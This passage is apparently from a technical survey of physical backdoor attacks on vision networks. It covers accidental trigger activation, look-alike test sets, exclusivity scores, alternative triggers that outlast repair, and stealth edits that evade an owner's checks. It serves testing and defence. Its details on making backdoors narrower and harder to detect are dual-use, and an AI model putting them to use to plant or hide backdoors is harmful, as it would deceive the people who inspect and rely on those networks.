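When a picture tilted slightly, AlexNet kept the same top class 93% of the time, but its top-five list changed by an average of almost one swap between neighbouring classes. The list may have changed a lot on some frames and not at all on others. Still, a rule that requires several classes to stay in order will usually miss more triggers than one that requires only the top class to stay the same.

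The better network helps the single-class rule more than the top-five rule. ResNet-50 changed its top class 38% to 52% less often than AlexNet did, but the disturbance in its top five was only 16% to 33% lower. A newer network might therefore widen the gap in hit rate between the two rules.

These networks ranked 1,000 classes, many of them similar, so their lists were probably easier to disturb than a list of ten. Even so, the rank rule in *StegoNet* had an F1 of about 1 at level 10. The chessboard may have produced unusually large gaps between the chosen scores, which would make it an easy trigger for a rank rule.

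### Limits of the design

The results depend on the gaps between that one chessboard's class scores, its top class and how rare the order of its scores is. A toy frog or a coffee mug could have given different curves. The test also used only one network, and retraining it from a different starting point would probably change the chessboard's scores and perhaps their order.

The single-class rule's poor result depends heavily on the small number of classes, ten. With 1,000 equally common classes, the rule would have about one false activation in this test instead of 100, and its F1 would be above 0.99 if it fired on every trigger. It would still fire on ordinary pictures of its class, however.

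The benign pictures came from ordinary classes, and Liu and colleagues mention no deliberate look-alikes among them, so we can't tell from the results whether a checked tablecloth would set off the rank rules. The benign pictures were apparently undistorted too. Bad light would distort benign pictures as well as triggered ones, and the distortion might push the benign ones towards the recorded order or away from it.

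The fine-tuned rule's F1 near 1 is the most impressive result, but also the most doubtful. The researchers fine-tuned and tested the rule on distorted copies of the same chessboard, and they don't say whether the two sets used different kinds of distortion, or even different pictures. If the sets overlapped, the score mainly shows that the network learned the distortions in its training images.

Robustness to one distortion often fails to carry over to another. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which networks fine-tuned on one type of blur did not generalize to other blurs. They also found that training a ResNet-50 on images with one kind of random noise did not make it more robust even to other kinds of noise. They discourage researchers from training on the test distortions and provide four others for use during development, including rain-like spatter and altered colour saturation.

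The 25 levels are also difficult to interpret. *StegoNet* does not define them in physical units such as degrees of rotation, and it combines different kinds of distortion into one score per level. Different distortions at the same level may not be equally hard to handle. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, AlexNet's error rate, averaged over five strengths, was 56.5% for changes in brightness and 92.3% for a type of noise that looks like scattered coloured dots. A rule could fail completely on noise and still have a respectable average score if it handled brightness well.

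Another gap is the choice of rules. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* lists missing baselines, the simpler methods a new one should beat, among its common pitfalls. The obvious baseline here is a distance rule, which is exact match with a tolerance. Exact match alone is easy to beat when the pictures vary, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rank rule is better than a distance rule with a sensible tolerance. A single-class rule with a confidence threshold would also have been a useful comparison.

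### What a repeat would need

Researchers repeating the comparison should use several current networks and many trigger pictures, including typical members of a class as well as odd images like the chessboard. They should add the distance rule and run each rule with ten classes and with 1,000. They would also need to report clean accuracy before and after fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues do not give for the fine-tuned rank rule.

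The distortions need updating too. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that networks trained on huge collections of web pictures have already seen blur, noise and compression damage, so a good result on these no longer shows that a network can handle something new. Their replacement has six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding the picture from small tiles or covering it with geometric shapes. Each comes in five strengths, from nearly harmless to so severe that a person or a modern network can only guess. One of the six lays a grid of lighter and darker cells over the picture. Applying it to benign pictures would be a good test of whether a rule recorded from a chessboard also responds to other chequered images.

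The fine-tuned rule should be tested on entirely different kinds of distortion from those used to adjust it. The test should still include ordinary changes in angle, distance and light, since a real camera produces them, but it should use photographs of real objects and report a count for each condition.

The results should give hits and false activations separately. *CIS-BA* (2025), a later study of object detectors (networks that locate and label several things in one picture), reports false activations separately. Its trigger is a particular spatial relation between two objects, and it tested video frames in which the objects did not quite meet the trigger conditions. The backdoor fired on 0.47% to 3.92% of these frames. In the video with the most unusual results, both the misses and the false activations occurred close to the boundary of the trigger conditions, a pattern that a single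 F1 score would have hidden.

A repeat would also need far more benign pictures. By the rule of three, about 30,000 benign pictures without an activation are needed to show that the false activation rate is below 0.01%.

The test should also include compressed copies of each network, because many devices use them. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* compressed a ResNet-50 to 8-bit numbers twice with the same method, using a different sample of 256 pictures each time to set the number ranges. The two copies disagreed on 3.4% of test pictures. A rank rule depends on more than the top class, so it could differ between such copies on even more pictures.

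## Testing with look-alike objects and unintended classes

Ordinary benign pictures, like those in *StegoNet*, are a fair sample of what a camera sees on most days, but a tester learns little from them about how a classifier responds to something similar to the trigger.

Three kinds of benign picture are more likely to set off a backdoor by accident:

- A look-alike is an object that resembles the trigger, such as a headband when the trigger is a bandana.
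- An unintended class is one that the attacker did not want to affect. If a yellow note should work only on stop signs, a warning sign with the same note belongs to an unintended class.
- A near miss is a scene that almost meets the trigger condition, such as a man in a hat when the trigger is a hat worn with a bow tie.

Machine learning researchers call such examples hard negatives, because the rule should not fire on them but easily might.

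### Why random pictures are an easy test

The false-activation rate on random benign pictures is a weighted average. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the pictures and sets off the behaviour at a rate $a_g$, the overall rate is

$$a = \sum_g w_g \, a_g$$

A rare group hardly affects this average, even if nearly every picture in it sets off the backdoor. Suppose one picture in 1,000 shows a look-alike and 50.8% of look-alikes activate the backdoor, a rate researchers measured for a fake beard. The look-alikes then add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. A tester who runs 1,000 random pictures has a 60% chance of seeing no activation from a look-alike. With ten independent pictures of look-alikes, the chance of seeing no activation is below 0.1%.

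Random pictures work well as a test when a backdoor responds to something common. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger and colleagues trained some face recognition networks with the trigger on the face and others with it elsewhere. When they moved a bandana from the face to the neck, one network's clean accuracy fell from 100% to 66%, though the attack still succeeded 88% of the time. Earrings caused a similar drop, large enough for any accuracy test to detect, and those networks often gave the target label to the clean faces they misclassified. The researchers believe the networks had linked ordinary facial features, rather than the earrings, with the target.

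A backdoor that responds only to things worn on the face passes the same test easily if nobody in the test pictures wears anything.

### Twenty-six accessories

In the supplement to the 2021 conference version of their paper, Wenger and colleagues reported an early attempt to measure this problem. It included the bandana experiment with 26 accessories, such as headbands, hats, eyeglasses, masks, scarves and jewellery. The researchers also tested these accessories on backdoors whose real trigger was a pair of sunglasses, and then tested 15 other pairs of sunglasses on the same backdoors.

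| Real trigger | Objects tested | False activations |
|---|---|---|
| Bandana | 26 accessories | Above 50% for more than half of them |
| Sunglasses | 26 accessories | 20% on average |
| Sunglasses | 15 other pairs of sunglasses | None for 14 of the pairs |
| Sunglasses, new networks trained without three eyeglass wearers | 26 accessories | Above 50% on average |
| Sunglasses, new networks trained without three eyeglass wearers | 15 other pairs of sunglasses | 100% for every pair |

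Headbands and hats were among the objects that most often falsely activated the bandana backdoor, as one might expect. For the sunglasses trigger, other sunglasses almost never activated the backdoor in the original networks, even though a person would call them the most similar objects to the trigger. The mixed set of accessories activated it a fifth of the time.

Some of these activations may be ordinary mistakes. A mask or a scarf hides part of the face, and a network guessing among ten names would choose the target about 10% of the time. Guessing can't explain rates above 50%, but it could account for a good part of the 20% average. The supplement has no results for the same accessories on a network without a backdoor, which would have shown how many of the activations were ordinary mistakes.

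### What the eyeglass wearers taught the network

Three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in their ordinary training photographs, which were labeled with their correct names. When the researchers trained new networks without these three people, all the other pairs of sunglasses set off the backdoor every time.

During training, a network can settle on any feature that separates the trigger pictures from the rest. If everyone else has a bare face, many features will do. Photographs of eyeglass wearers under their own names rule some of them out:

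| Feature the network might use | Works if all other faces are bare | Works if some people wear eyeglasses | Would other sunglasses activate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything on the face | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anything over the eyes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dark lenses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Details of this pair | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

The results without the eyeglass wearers match the top row, since even the 26 mixed accessories activated the backdoor more than half the time, while the results with them match the bottom row. This is a little surprising, because clear eyeglasses don't rule out "dark lenses" as the rule, and a network that relied on dark lenses would have responded to most of the 15 other pairs. Apparently the network learned a narrower rule than it needed to exclude clear eyeglasses.

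However, removing three people also reduced the number of classes from ten to seven and left the network with fewer photographs, and either change could have made the backdoor broader. A better control would have removed three people without eyeglasses, or kept all ten people and removed only the photographs with eyeglasses. Still, the removal of eyeglasses is the most plausible cause of such a large jump, from almost no activations to 100%.

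False activations may depend partly on training pictures that the attacker never touched, in which case a tester can't judge the risk from the trigger alone. For example, the same trigger could create a broad backdoor at a company whose staff photographs show only bare faces, but a narrow one at a company where many people wear glasses.

Varied training pictures generally improve recognition, but they can also make a planted response narrower and so harder to find by testing similar objects. This limits what an inspector can conclude from a clean result. An inspector testing the original networks would have found no sign of the backdoor with 14 of the 15 pairs of sunglasses.

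### The real trigger on the wrong person

Wenger and colleagues studied which objects set off a backdoor. Dao and colleagues (2024), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, studied backdoors that should activate only when one particular person, the source class, wears the object.

The researchers introduced two rates for accidental activations. The false positive rate is how often the classifier gives the target label to pictures of the source person with a look-alike object. The suspicion rate is how often it gives that label to pictures of other people with the real trigger. The researchers measured both rates with 8,104 extra images and chose the look-alikes by their own judgement.

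| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Hits | Look-alikes on the source person | Real trigger on other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake beard | 99.9% | 98.7% | 50.8% | 12.5% |
| Sunglasses | 99.3% | 97.5% | 0.7% | 13.9% |

Based on the clean accuracy, the fake-beard backdoor could have falsely activated on at most 0.1% of the ordinary test pictures. Look-alikes on the source person were at least 500 times as likely to activate it.

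The two triggers have similar suspicion rates but very different look-alike rates, so neither rate can substitute for the other. A low rate for look-alike sunglasses also doesn't mean that sunglasses are a narrow trigger in general, because the rate went from almost zero to 100% with the same kind of trigger in the experiment with the eyeglass wearers.

Dao and colleagues also noticed that some training pictures of a target person showed eyeglasses, which might have acted as a weak version of the trigger. The network learns from eyeglasses on other people that eyewear doesn't indicate the target, but it may learn the opposite from eyeglasses on the target. This remains a guess because the researchers did not test it by removing the pictures of the target with eyeglasses.

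The two rates leave out one combination:

| | Real trigger | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Source person | Hit rate | False positive rate |
| Anyone else | Suspicion rate | Not measured |

The missing case, other people wearing look-alike objects, is probably the most common in practice, because far more people wear ordinary sunglasses than the attacker's exact pair. Replacing the original fake beard with a look-alike roughly halved the activation rate on the source person, from 98.7% to 50.8%. If it also halved the rate for other people, that rate would fall from 12.5% to about 6%. This is only a rough estimate because the two effects may not multiply this way, so testers should measure this case directly.

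An average over people can also hide large differences between them, and Dao and colleagues' results give a reason to expect such differences. In two backdoors with the same target, the attack succeeded 99.0% of the time on one source person and 86.8% on another. Even without a backdoor, a network had much more trouble recognising the first person wearing the trigger. Assuming the researchers used the usual loss function, the network typically gave the correct name a probability of about 0.50 for the first person and 0.996 for the second. An object that covers the features a network uses to recognise someone leaves less evidence for the correct name. The same may be true of people the attacker never meant to affect.

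Dao, Doan and Wong presented a heavily revised version of the paper at the AAAI conference in 2026. The face dataset in this version includes 100 people, and the main text does not report either rate for accidental activations.

This is unfortunate, because the data would suit the question well. Ninety of the 100 people come from a public collection of celebrity photographs, some of which presumably show real beards and glasses. If training on such pictures narrows a backdoor, a network trained without them should respond to look-alike beards more often. The researchers also planted backdoors in networks that classify animals. One of these networks should label a cat with a tennis ball as a "koala". An obvious test is to show it a dog with a tennis ball, which is a common sight.

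### What counterexamples changed

Both research groups tried to reduce accidental activations by changing the training. Wenger and colleagues added photographs of their volunteers in five other bandanas, labelled with the wearers' real names. Dao and colleagues penalized the network for giving the target label to other people who wore the real trigger.

For the bandana, the supplement shows the new rates only as bars in a chart, without exact figures, and describes them as much lower but not zero. Dao and colleagues give numbers:

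| Trigger | Pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake beard | Real trigger on other people | 12.5% | 3.9% |
| Fake beard | Look-alikes on the source person | 50.8% | 49.7% |
| Sunglasses | Real trigger on other people | 13.9% | 2.5% |
| Sunglasses | Look-alikes on the source person | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The hit rates stayed the same, and clean accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. An inspector could not tell from either of these common measures which version of the network was in use.

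The penalty targeted activations by other people and reduced them by roughly 70% to 80%, while the differences for look-alikes are too small to mean much. The bandana photographs also reduced activations by objects that were not bandanas. Perhaps the five bandanas kept the network from relying on a crude feature such as "cloth on the head", which headbands and hats share. Photographs of other people wearing the actual fake beard do not train the network to distinguish that beard from a similar one.

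Dao and colleagues consider the suspicion rate the more important of the two, because an innocent person who gets the wrong name may draw attention to the backdoor. Whether it is more important depends on how often each case occurs. They also point out, correctly, that an attacker cannot foresee every similar object.

Suppose that at some office door, 0.5% of pictures show the source person with something like the fake beard, and 0.1% show somebody else in the real one. Before the penalty, these two groups cause false activations on

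$$0.005 \times 0.508 + 0.001 \times 0.125 \approx 0.27\%$$

of all pictures. After the penalty, the figure is 0.25%, so a large improvement in the suspicion rate makes almost no difference. Now suppose instead that the trigger is a popular model of sunglasses and that 2% of pictures show other people wearing it. The penalty then lowers false activations in this group from 0.28% of all pictures to 0.05%.

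### Scenes just outside the condition

Some triggers require a combination of objects or a particular arrangement. For these, the most informative benign pictures are the ones that almost meet the condition.

The face recognition networks with a two-object trigger, such as a hat and a bow tie, gave the target label to only 1.2% of faces with one of the two objects. This is limited evidence of a precise backdoor because, as Raj, Pal and Arora explain in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, the training data included correctly labelled faces with only one object. The networks were much less precise about colour. In one case, two objects that differed slightly in colour from the originals produced the target label 99.68% of the time.

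*CIS-BA* reports more detailed results on spatial triggers, though for object detectors rather than image classifiers. The trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead. One type of attack was meant to make the detector label that person "stop sign", and another was meant to make it fail to detect the person at all.

A tester can write the condition with the edges of the boxes that the detector draws around the two objects, measured in pixels from the left and top of the picture. If $L$, $R$, $T$ and $B$ are the left, right, top and bottom edges, and the subscripts stand for person and umbrella, the smallest margin is

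$$m = \min(L_p - L_u,\; R_u - R_p,\; T_p - T_u,\; B_u - T_p)$$

The trigger is present when $m$ is greater than zero, which requires the person's sides to be within the umbrella's width and the top of the head to be between the umbrella's top and bottom. If one shoulder sticks out by two pixels, $m$ is −2 and the scene is a near miss.

The researchers tested two versions of a detector called YOLO on video frames that did not meet the condition:

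| Video | Frames | False "stop sign", YOLO-V3 | False "stop sign", YOLO-V8 | False disappearance, YOLO-V3 | False disappearance, YOLO-V8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,292 | 1.00% | 0.78% | 0.00% | 0.31% |
| 8 | 1,090 | 0.92% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| 9 | 817 | 1.47% | 10.99% | 1.40% | 4.47% |
| Average | | 1.13% | 3.92% | 0.47% | 1.62% |

The published rates range from 0.47% to 3.92%, but they are averages over three videos, and one video had a rate of almost 11%. For YOLO-V8, about 90 of the roughly 100 false "stop sign" frames came from video 9, where the errors lay close to the boundary of the condition.

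Video 9 was also the only one with a different umbrella, so the boundary may not be the whole explanation. The choice of network mattered too. YOLO-V3 labelled only 1.47% of the same frames "stop sign". Some errors may not be real, because when $m$ is −1 or −2, a slightly different box around the person could turn a false activation into a hit.

A more useful report would give the false-activation rate for separate ranges of $m$. Suppose that 20% of benign frames within ten pixels of the boundary set off the backdoor and that no others do. The average rate is then 1% if 5% of the benign frames are this close and 10% if half of them are, although the network is the same. Without the distances, readers can't tell whether a low average comes from a precise network or from a test with few difficult frames.

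### Traffic cones and open roads

A tester can choose look-alikes for an umbrella, but cannot plan for everything a car may encounter on a public road. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied networks that find lane markings in road pictures. These networks are not image classifiers either, because they output a set of lines instead of a class. The triggers were traffic cones and patches of mud, which made the network shift, rotate or lose the lanes.

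The researchers call false positives "inevitable in any backdoor attack" in an open-world setting. This is easy to believe for mud and cones. They found cone-like shapes in only 129 images in their dataset and found no mud-like textures, but a driver passing through roadworks may see 129 cones in a few minutes. A low false-activation rate on the dataset would therefore be weak evidence of a low rate on such a road.

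The claim doesn't hold for every kind of trigger, because an exact-match rule on a network's scores would almost never fire by accident, even in open use. The claim is more convincing for physical objects that a network has to recognise in varying conditions.

Liao and colleagues also give a false positive rate of 8.2% on benign road pictures, but this may be the error rate of the similarity measure that separates their triggers from harmless patterns, rather than of the lane detector. They mention the figure while describing that measure, and their accuracy results support this reading. If 8.2% of ordinary pictures had set off the attack, accuracy on clean pictures should have fallen by nearly eight percentage points. On the dataset they name as an example, it fell by between 0.1 and 1.5 points in the four networks.

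### Choosing look-alikes by search

Dao and colleagues picked their look-alikes by judgement, and most testers would probably do the same. The sunglasses results show why this is risky, since a scarf may affect a network's output more than another pair of sunglasses does. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger can't list similar objects to test.

Raj, Pal and Arora used the network's responses to choose look-alike objects. They collected pictures of 50 accessories similar but not identical to the attackers' objects, such as another model of red sunglasses. They then pasted candidates onto clean faces and measured how often the target label appeared. For 92% of the 50 networks they tested, each with a different single-object backdoor, the accessory their search ranked highest produced the target label on more than 80% of faces. Simply trying every accessory at several positions and sizes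 reached 82%.

These figures are for the most effective object the search could find, at the best position and size, so they are not false-activation rates for ordinary look-alikes, such as whatever hat a person happens to wear. They do show that most of these backdoors responded strongly to at least one object that the attacker had not used. That object sometimes differed from the original in type or colour. An object matching the original in both was among the top five results for only 74% of the networks.

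The researchers also ran the same search on ten networks without a backdoor. In about half of them, at least one accessory made the network assign more than 80% of faces to a single name. Raj and colleagues call these responses inadvertent backdoors.

### A combined test set

A good test puts all three kinds of hard negative beside ordinary pictures and real trigger pictures. For a face recognition network in which a particular bandana should turn one employee into another, it could look like this:

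| Group | Example pictures | What a high rate would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger pictures | The source employee in the bandana | The backdoor works |
| Ordinary pictures | A typical week at the door | The behaviour occurs in normal use |
| Look-alikes, source employee | The same employee in other bandanas, headbands, hats and scarves | The network responds to a broad type of object |
| Real trigger, other people | Colleagues in the attacker's bandana | The response is not limited to the source employee |
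| Look-alikes, other people | Colleagues in their own hats and scarves | Strangers to the attack can set it off |
| Near misses | The bandana around the neck, in a hand or on a coat hook | The bandana doesn't have to be on the face |

The easiest way to fill the middle rows is to have every person wear every object. With 20 people and 15 objects, this takes 300 photographs, plus one of each person with a bare face. The tester can then see whether activations depend on the object, the person or the particular pairing. Because photographs that share a person or an object are not independent, conclusions about new people rest on a sample of 20, and conclusions about new objects on a sample of 15.

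Given the results of the sunglasses experiment, the objects should include some that don't resemble the trigger. The tester can use a search to find a few more, but should report them separately because the network determined which objects were chosen. The people should include some who wear glasses or hats in the training pictures and some who don't.

Every picture should also go through a comparable network without a backdoor, if one exists. Suppose the suspect network labels 30% of faces wearing a mask as the target. If the clean network does the same for 28%, the mask is making people hard to recognise, but if it does so for only 2%, the difference needs another explanation.

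The groups change somewhat for a rule that reads output scores and starts a separate action. If the trigger is a chessboard, look-alikes include checked tablecloths, chequered flags and crossword puzzles. There may be no source class, but there can still be an unintended setting, such as a chess club, where boards are common. For a rank rule, near misses are pictures whose scores are almost in the recorded order, for example with two neighbours swapped. A tester can find these by sorting a large collection of benign pictures by their scores, without guessing which objects the network might score similarly.

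The results should give a count and a rate for each group, and for each object and person within it. A pooled rate would mostly reflect the mix of objects the tester had available, such as the number of hats. If someone later records how common each group is at a particular door or on a particular road, the separate rates can be weighted by those frequencies and added to estimate the overall rate there.

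## Why tolerance to change widens what sets off a trigger

A sticker looks slightly different in every photograph because the light changes its colours, the angle changes its outline, and compression adds small errors. For the trigger to work despite these changes, the network has to respond to a region of inputs. Any other input in that region also sets off the behaviour, as the look-alike beards did about half the time. Rules on output scores have the same trade-off, since a rank rule can tolerate changed scores only by accepting every set of scores in the recorded order.

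The region grows quickly with the tolerance. A colour patch of 3 by 3 pixels has 27 numbers. If a network accepts any version in which each number is at most 5% off, doubling the tolerance to 10% makes the region $2^{27}$ times as large, or about 134 million times. But the false-activation rate may not rise, because it depends on how many benign pictures fall inside the region, and most of the added versions are speckled squares that a camera is unlikely to record. A wider tolerance is more likely to raise the rate if the trigger is a plain yellow square and many benign pictures contain yellow objects.

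### A score for exclusivity

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, introduced a score for how narrowly a backdoor responds to its original trigger, which they call exclusivity. An altered trigger that still works is a "fuzzy trigger" in their terms, and one that fails is an "ineffective trigger". The score is

$$\text{Excl} = 1 - \left(\frac{\lVert \delta_{\max} \rVert_p}{\lVert \delta_b \rVert_p}\right)^{(t_{\max} - t_{\min})\sqrt{N}}$$

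- $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest change to the trigger that still leaves it working.
- $\delta_b$ is the largest change possible, which moves every value in the trigger to the farther end of its allowed range.
- $\lVert \cdot \rVert_p$ is the size of a change. The default is $p = 2$, the ordinary Euclidean distance.
- $t_{\min}$ and $t_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest allowed values.
- $N$ is the number of pixels in the trigger.

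The fraction is how much of the possible change the trigger can tolerate. Exclusivity is near 0 when the fraction is close to 1, because almost any altered version works, and near 1 when the fraction is close to 0, because only the original works. Qiu and colleagues point out that a trigger with very high exclusivity can fail after even minor changes, which would make it useless in front of a camera.

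The exponent makes scores hard to compare. With values from 0 to 1, it is 3 for a 3-by-3 patch and 32 for a pattern that covers a 32-by-32 picture:

| Share of the possible change tolerated | Exclusivity, 3-by-3 patch | Exclusivity, 32-by-32 pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 50% | 0.875 | 1.000 |
| 90% | 0.271 | 0.966 |
| 99% | 0.030 | 0.275 |

A large pattern that tolerates 90% of the possible change therefore seems highly exclusive. The score also depends on the scale of the values. Recording them from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies the exponent by 255, which raises the patch's score from 0.271 to almost 1 even though the network is the same. Scores are therefore comparable only between triggers of similar size on the same scale.

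A tester also has to estimate $\delta_{\max}$ by searching, because calculating it exactly is impractical for a deep network. If the search misses the largest change that still activates the backdoor, the backdoor looks more exclusive than it is.

The exclusivity score doesn't quite measure the opposite of robustness, although Qiu and colleagues compare the two properties to the two sides of a coin. The score uses the largest change, in whichever direction, that still leaves the trigger working. A yellow square might still work after fading almost to white, yet fail if a few of its pixels turn blue. Its exclusivity would be low because it tolerates fading, but it would still be fragile.

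The researchers also raised the exclusivity of several older backdoors, which helped these to avoid detection.

### Trigger strength in training and in use

The region can be lopsided. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varied the strength of triggers for seven types of backdoor on four image datasets. Strength could mean a patch's opacity, its size, or how much a filter distorts the image. In general, networks trained on a weak trigger also responded to stronger versions, while those trained on a strong trigger often didn't respond to weaker ones.

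These are the results for a square patch on small colour photographs:

| Opacity in training | Opacity in use | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 96.54% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 99.75% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 99.65% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.62% |

An average over different strengths can hide the point at which a trigger stops working. Among the networks that had learned the patch at a single opacity, the best worst-case success rate was 10.61%, about chance for ten classes. The average success rate without mixed opacities was 84.67%.

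Attacks with real stickers and translucent plastic sheets also succeeded only when the object was larger or more opaque than the trigger used in training. A backdoor trained on a faint trigger may therefore respond to many bolder marks that resemble it. Lin and colleagues tested the planted triggers at other strengths but did not test ordinary objects, so the effect on false activations is still unknown.

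A bolder version of a trigger doesn't always work. On face pictures, networks that had learned a small white ring often failed to respond to a larger one, perhaps because the two rings hardly overlap. A fan-shaped flower worked better at larger sizes.

Lin and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues use "strong" differently. Lin's group compares faint and bold versions of the same patch and concludes that strong, or bold, training triggers produce more exclusive backdoors. Qiu's group blames low exclusivity on "strong trigger features", meaning features that a network learns easily, such as a fixed patch. Both conclusions can hold, because a patch can be easy to learn and still produce a narrower response when it is bold in training.

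### Other patterns that lead to the same label

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, and cryptographers design it so that nobody can find two files with the same code. Backdoors have no such protection, and Abad and colleagues asked whether two different triggers can "collide" in a similar way. Their argument has four steps:

1. A classifier's features contain less detail than the picture, so many different pictures can have similar features.
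2. Training on poisoned pictures teaches the network to give the target label to a region of feature space. The original trigger moves pictures into that region.
3. A practical trigger survives small changes such as compression, so most inputs close to a triggered picture must also end up in the region.
4. Any other change to a picture that moves its features in the same way will produce the target label, which makes it an alternative trigger.

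They write the third step as

$$P\big(f(\pi(x) + \delta) = y_t,\ \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \eta$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the picture with the trigger, $\delta$ is a change no larger than $\varepsilon$, $f$ gives the network's label, $y_t$ is the target label and $\eta$ is a small number. The researchers assume the same stability for clean pictures. Both assumptions can hold because they require only that most small changes leave the label alone. Removing a small trigger is itself a small change, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, the changes that remove it can be a tiny share of all possible small changes.

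The argument is plausible but incomplete. The third step guarantees only that close variants of the original trigger work. The claim that quite different-looking patterns also work depends on the first step, which does not show that such patterns lead to this particular region. The paper gives an assumption and an interpretation, not the theoretical proof mentioned in its abstract.

Another difficulty is that Abad and colleagues at one point define the region as all features that receive the target label. If the target is "frog", the region also includes ordinary frog photographs. A pattern that produces the label "frog" is therefore in the region by definition, but it may not have used the backdoor.

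A separate test supports the idea of a common route through feature space. The researchers estimated the average shift that a corner patch causes in the features, then applied different amounts of it to the features of 100 clean photographs. The target label's average probability rose from about 7% with no shift to about 90% with 60% of the shift and almost 100% with all of it.

### How well the alternatives worked

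Abad and colleagues tested two common networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain small photographs in 10, 100 and 200 classes respectively. They planted four types of backdoor: a corner patch, a faint cartoon over the whole picture, a slight warp, and a pattern that differs from picture to picture. Before any repair, alternative patterns produced the target label 63% to 100% of the time.

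The researchers then tried to repair the networks. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) retrains a network to resemble a clean one, and BAN retrains it while disturbing its neurons. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Repair method | Original trigger after repair | Alternative patterns after repair |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 9% to 21% | 74% to 87% |
| NAD | 8% to 10% | 63% to 85% |

The original trigger's success rate had fallen to roughly the level of guessing in most cases, but the alternative triggers still worked. The paper's introduction gives their success rate after repair as over 90%, higher than any result for these two methods. The researchers also tried a third method, retraining the networks on pictures that had the original trigger and correct labels, and report that alternatives often remained highly effective.

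An owner who tests only the original trigger after a repair can therefore overestimate how well the repair worked. It is less clear whether the remaining weakness is the backdoor.

### Patterns from a search and patterns in the world

Abad and colleagues computed each alternative pattern for one specific picture and one specific network. In the main experiment, the pattern could change every pixel value by up to an eighth of its full range. A camera is very unlikely to record such a pattern by chance, so the 99% success rate in this experiment doesn't mean that ordinary pictures often activate the backdoor.

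One of their results suggests the opposite. When they altered pictures to make backdoored networks give any wrong label, that label was seldom the backdoor's target. For ResNet-18 with the warping backdoor on CIFAR-10, it was the target only 1.03% of the time, compared with 10% for an even spread over ten classes. Most ordinary pictures were apparently far from the region that leads to the target label. The researchers rightly add that this doesn't show a network is free of backdoors.

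Their experiment also lacks an important control, because the paper reports no search for alternative triggers on clean networks. It shows only that the original triggers had no effect on them. Clean networks are often vulnerable to adversarial examples, which can look just like alternative triggers. A standard adversarial search, with no guidance towards the backdoor, reached the target label on 97% to 99% of CIFAR-10 pictures for three of the four backdoors. The alternatives shifted the features in the same direction as the original trigger, but the researchers designed their search to produce this similarity. An unknown share of the alternatives may therefore be ordinary adversarial examples.

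Reese and colleagues describe an experiment that did include clean networks. Testers searched for patches that would make traffic-sign classifiers give consistent wrong labels. In backdoored networks, they sometimes rediscovered the planted behaviour. Of the small patches on the sign that were tested on a trigger's source class and worked more than 80% of the time, 73% produced the planted trigger's target label.

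After the testers set aside patches that had recovered a planted trigger, the rest had similar success rates in clean and backdoored networks. None of the remaining small patches on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked. So a search finds weaknesses in both types of network, but the strongest ones are more likely to be planted.

The testers also replaced the computed patches with plain black, random noise or an unfamiliar traffic sign. Small patches of noise and small unfamiliar signs almost always had success rates below 10%, and black patches occasionally did better. These replacements are closer to everyday conditions than computed patterns are, and the results suggest that an arbitrary sticker rarely acts as a trigger for these networks.

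### Responses that a test set does not reveal

Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, studied responses so narrow that an owner's tests usually miss them. Their attacker edits a finished network directly, without retraining it. The owner has a secret set of test pictures, $V$, and checks whether the network's outputs on them have changed. If $F$ is the original output and $F_a$ the output after the edit, the attack succeeds when

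$$|F(u) - F_a(u)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } u \text{ in } V \qquad \text{and} \qquad |F(u') - F_a(u')| \ge \Delta$$

where $u'$ is one input that the attacker has chosen, $\varepsilon$ is zero or very small, and $\Delta$ is large enough to change the label.

A single neuron can be enough to implement a trigger rule if it activates only when a picture's features lie far enough in one particular direction. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are usually almost at right angles, so few ordinary pictures will lie far in the chosen direction. If the chance that any one test picture activates the neuron is at most $c$, the chance that at least one of $M$ test pictures does so is at most $Mc$. This limit grows only in proportion to $M$, but $c$ shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

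In an example with 200 dimensions and 2,500 test pictures, Tyukin and colleagues calculate that the attack goes unnoticed with a probability of at least 95.6%. With ten times as many pictures, this lower bound falls to about 56%. The 95.6% figure assumes that the attacker can produce the intended features to within 1%. If the error is 5%, the bound falls to 10.5%, and at 10% the formula gives no useful bound. A different formula, which makes stronger assumptions about how the test pictures are spread out, still gives a bound of 88.6% at 10% error.

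In experiments with handwritten digits, the added neuron went undetected in all 20 attempts on a test set of nearly 2,500 pictures. With colour photographs and 1,000 test pictures, it went undetected in 13 of 20. In the other seven, at least one ordinary picture also activated the neuron, though perhaps too weakly to change the label. The network for colour photographs had 128 features, but only about nine were above zero for a typical picture, so its feature space effectively had far fewer dimensions. Reducing the dimensions in the digit experiment likewise cut the number of undetected attempts from 20 to 10.

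Even this response covers more than one input. In these experiments, the neuron began to respond at about 95% of the trigger's distance in the chosen direction, so any picture at least that far along will activate it, though none of the test pictures were.

### Why the two results are compatible

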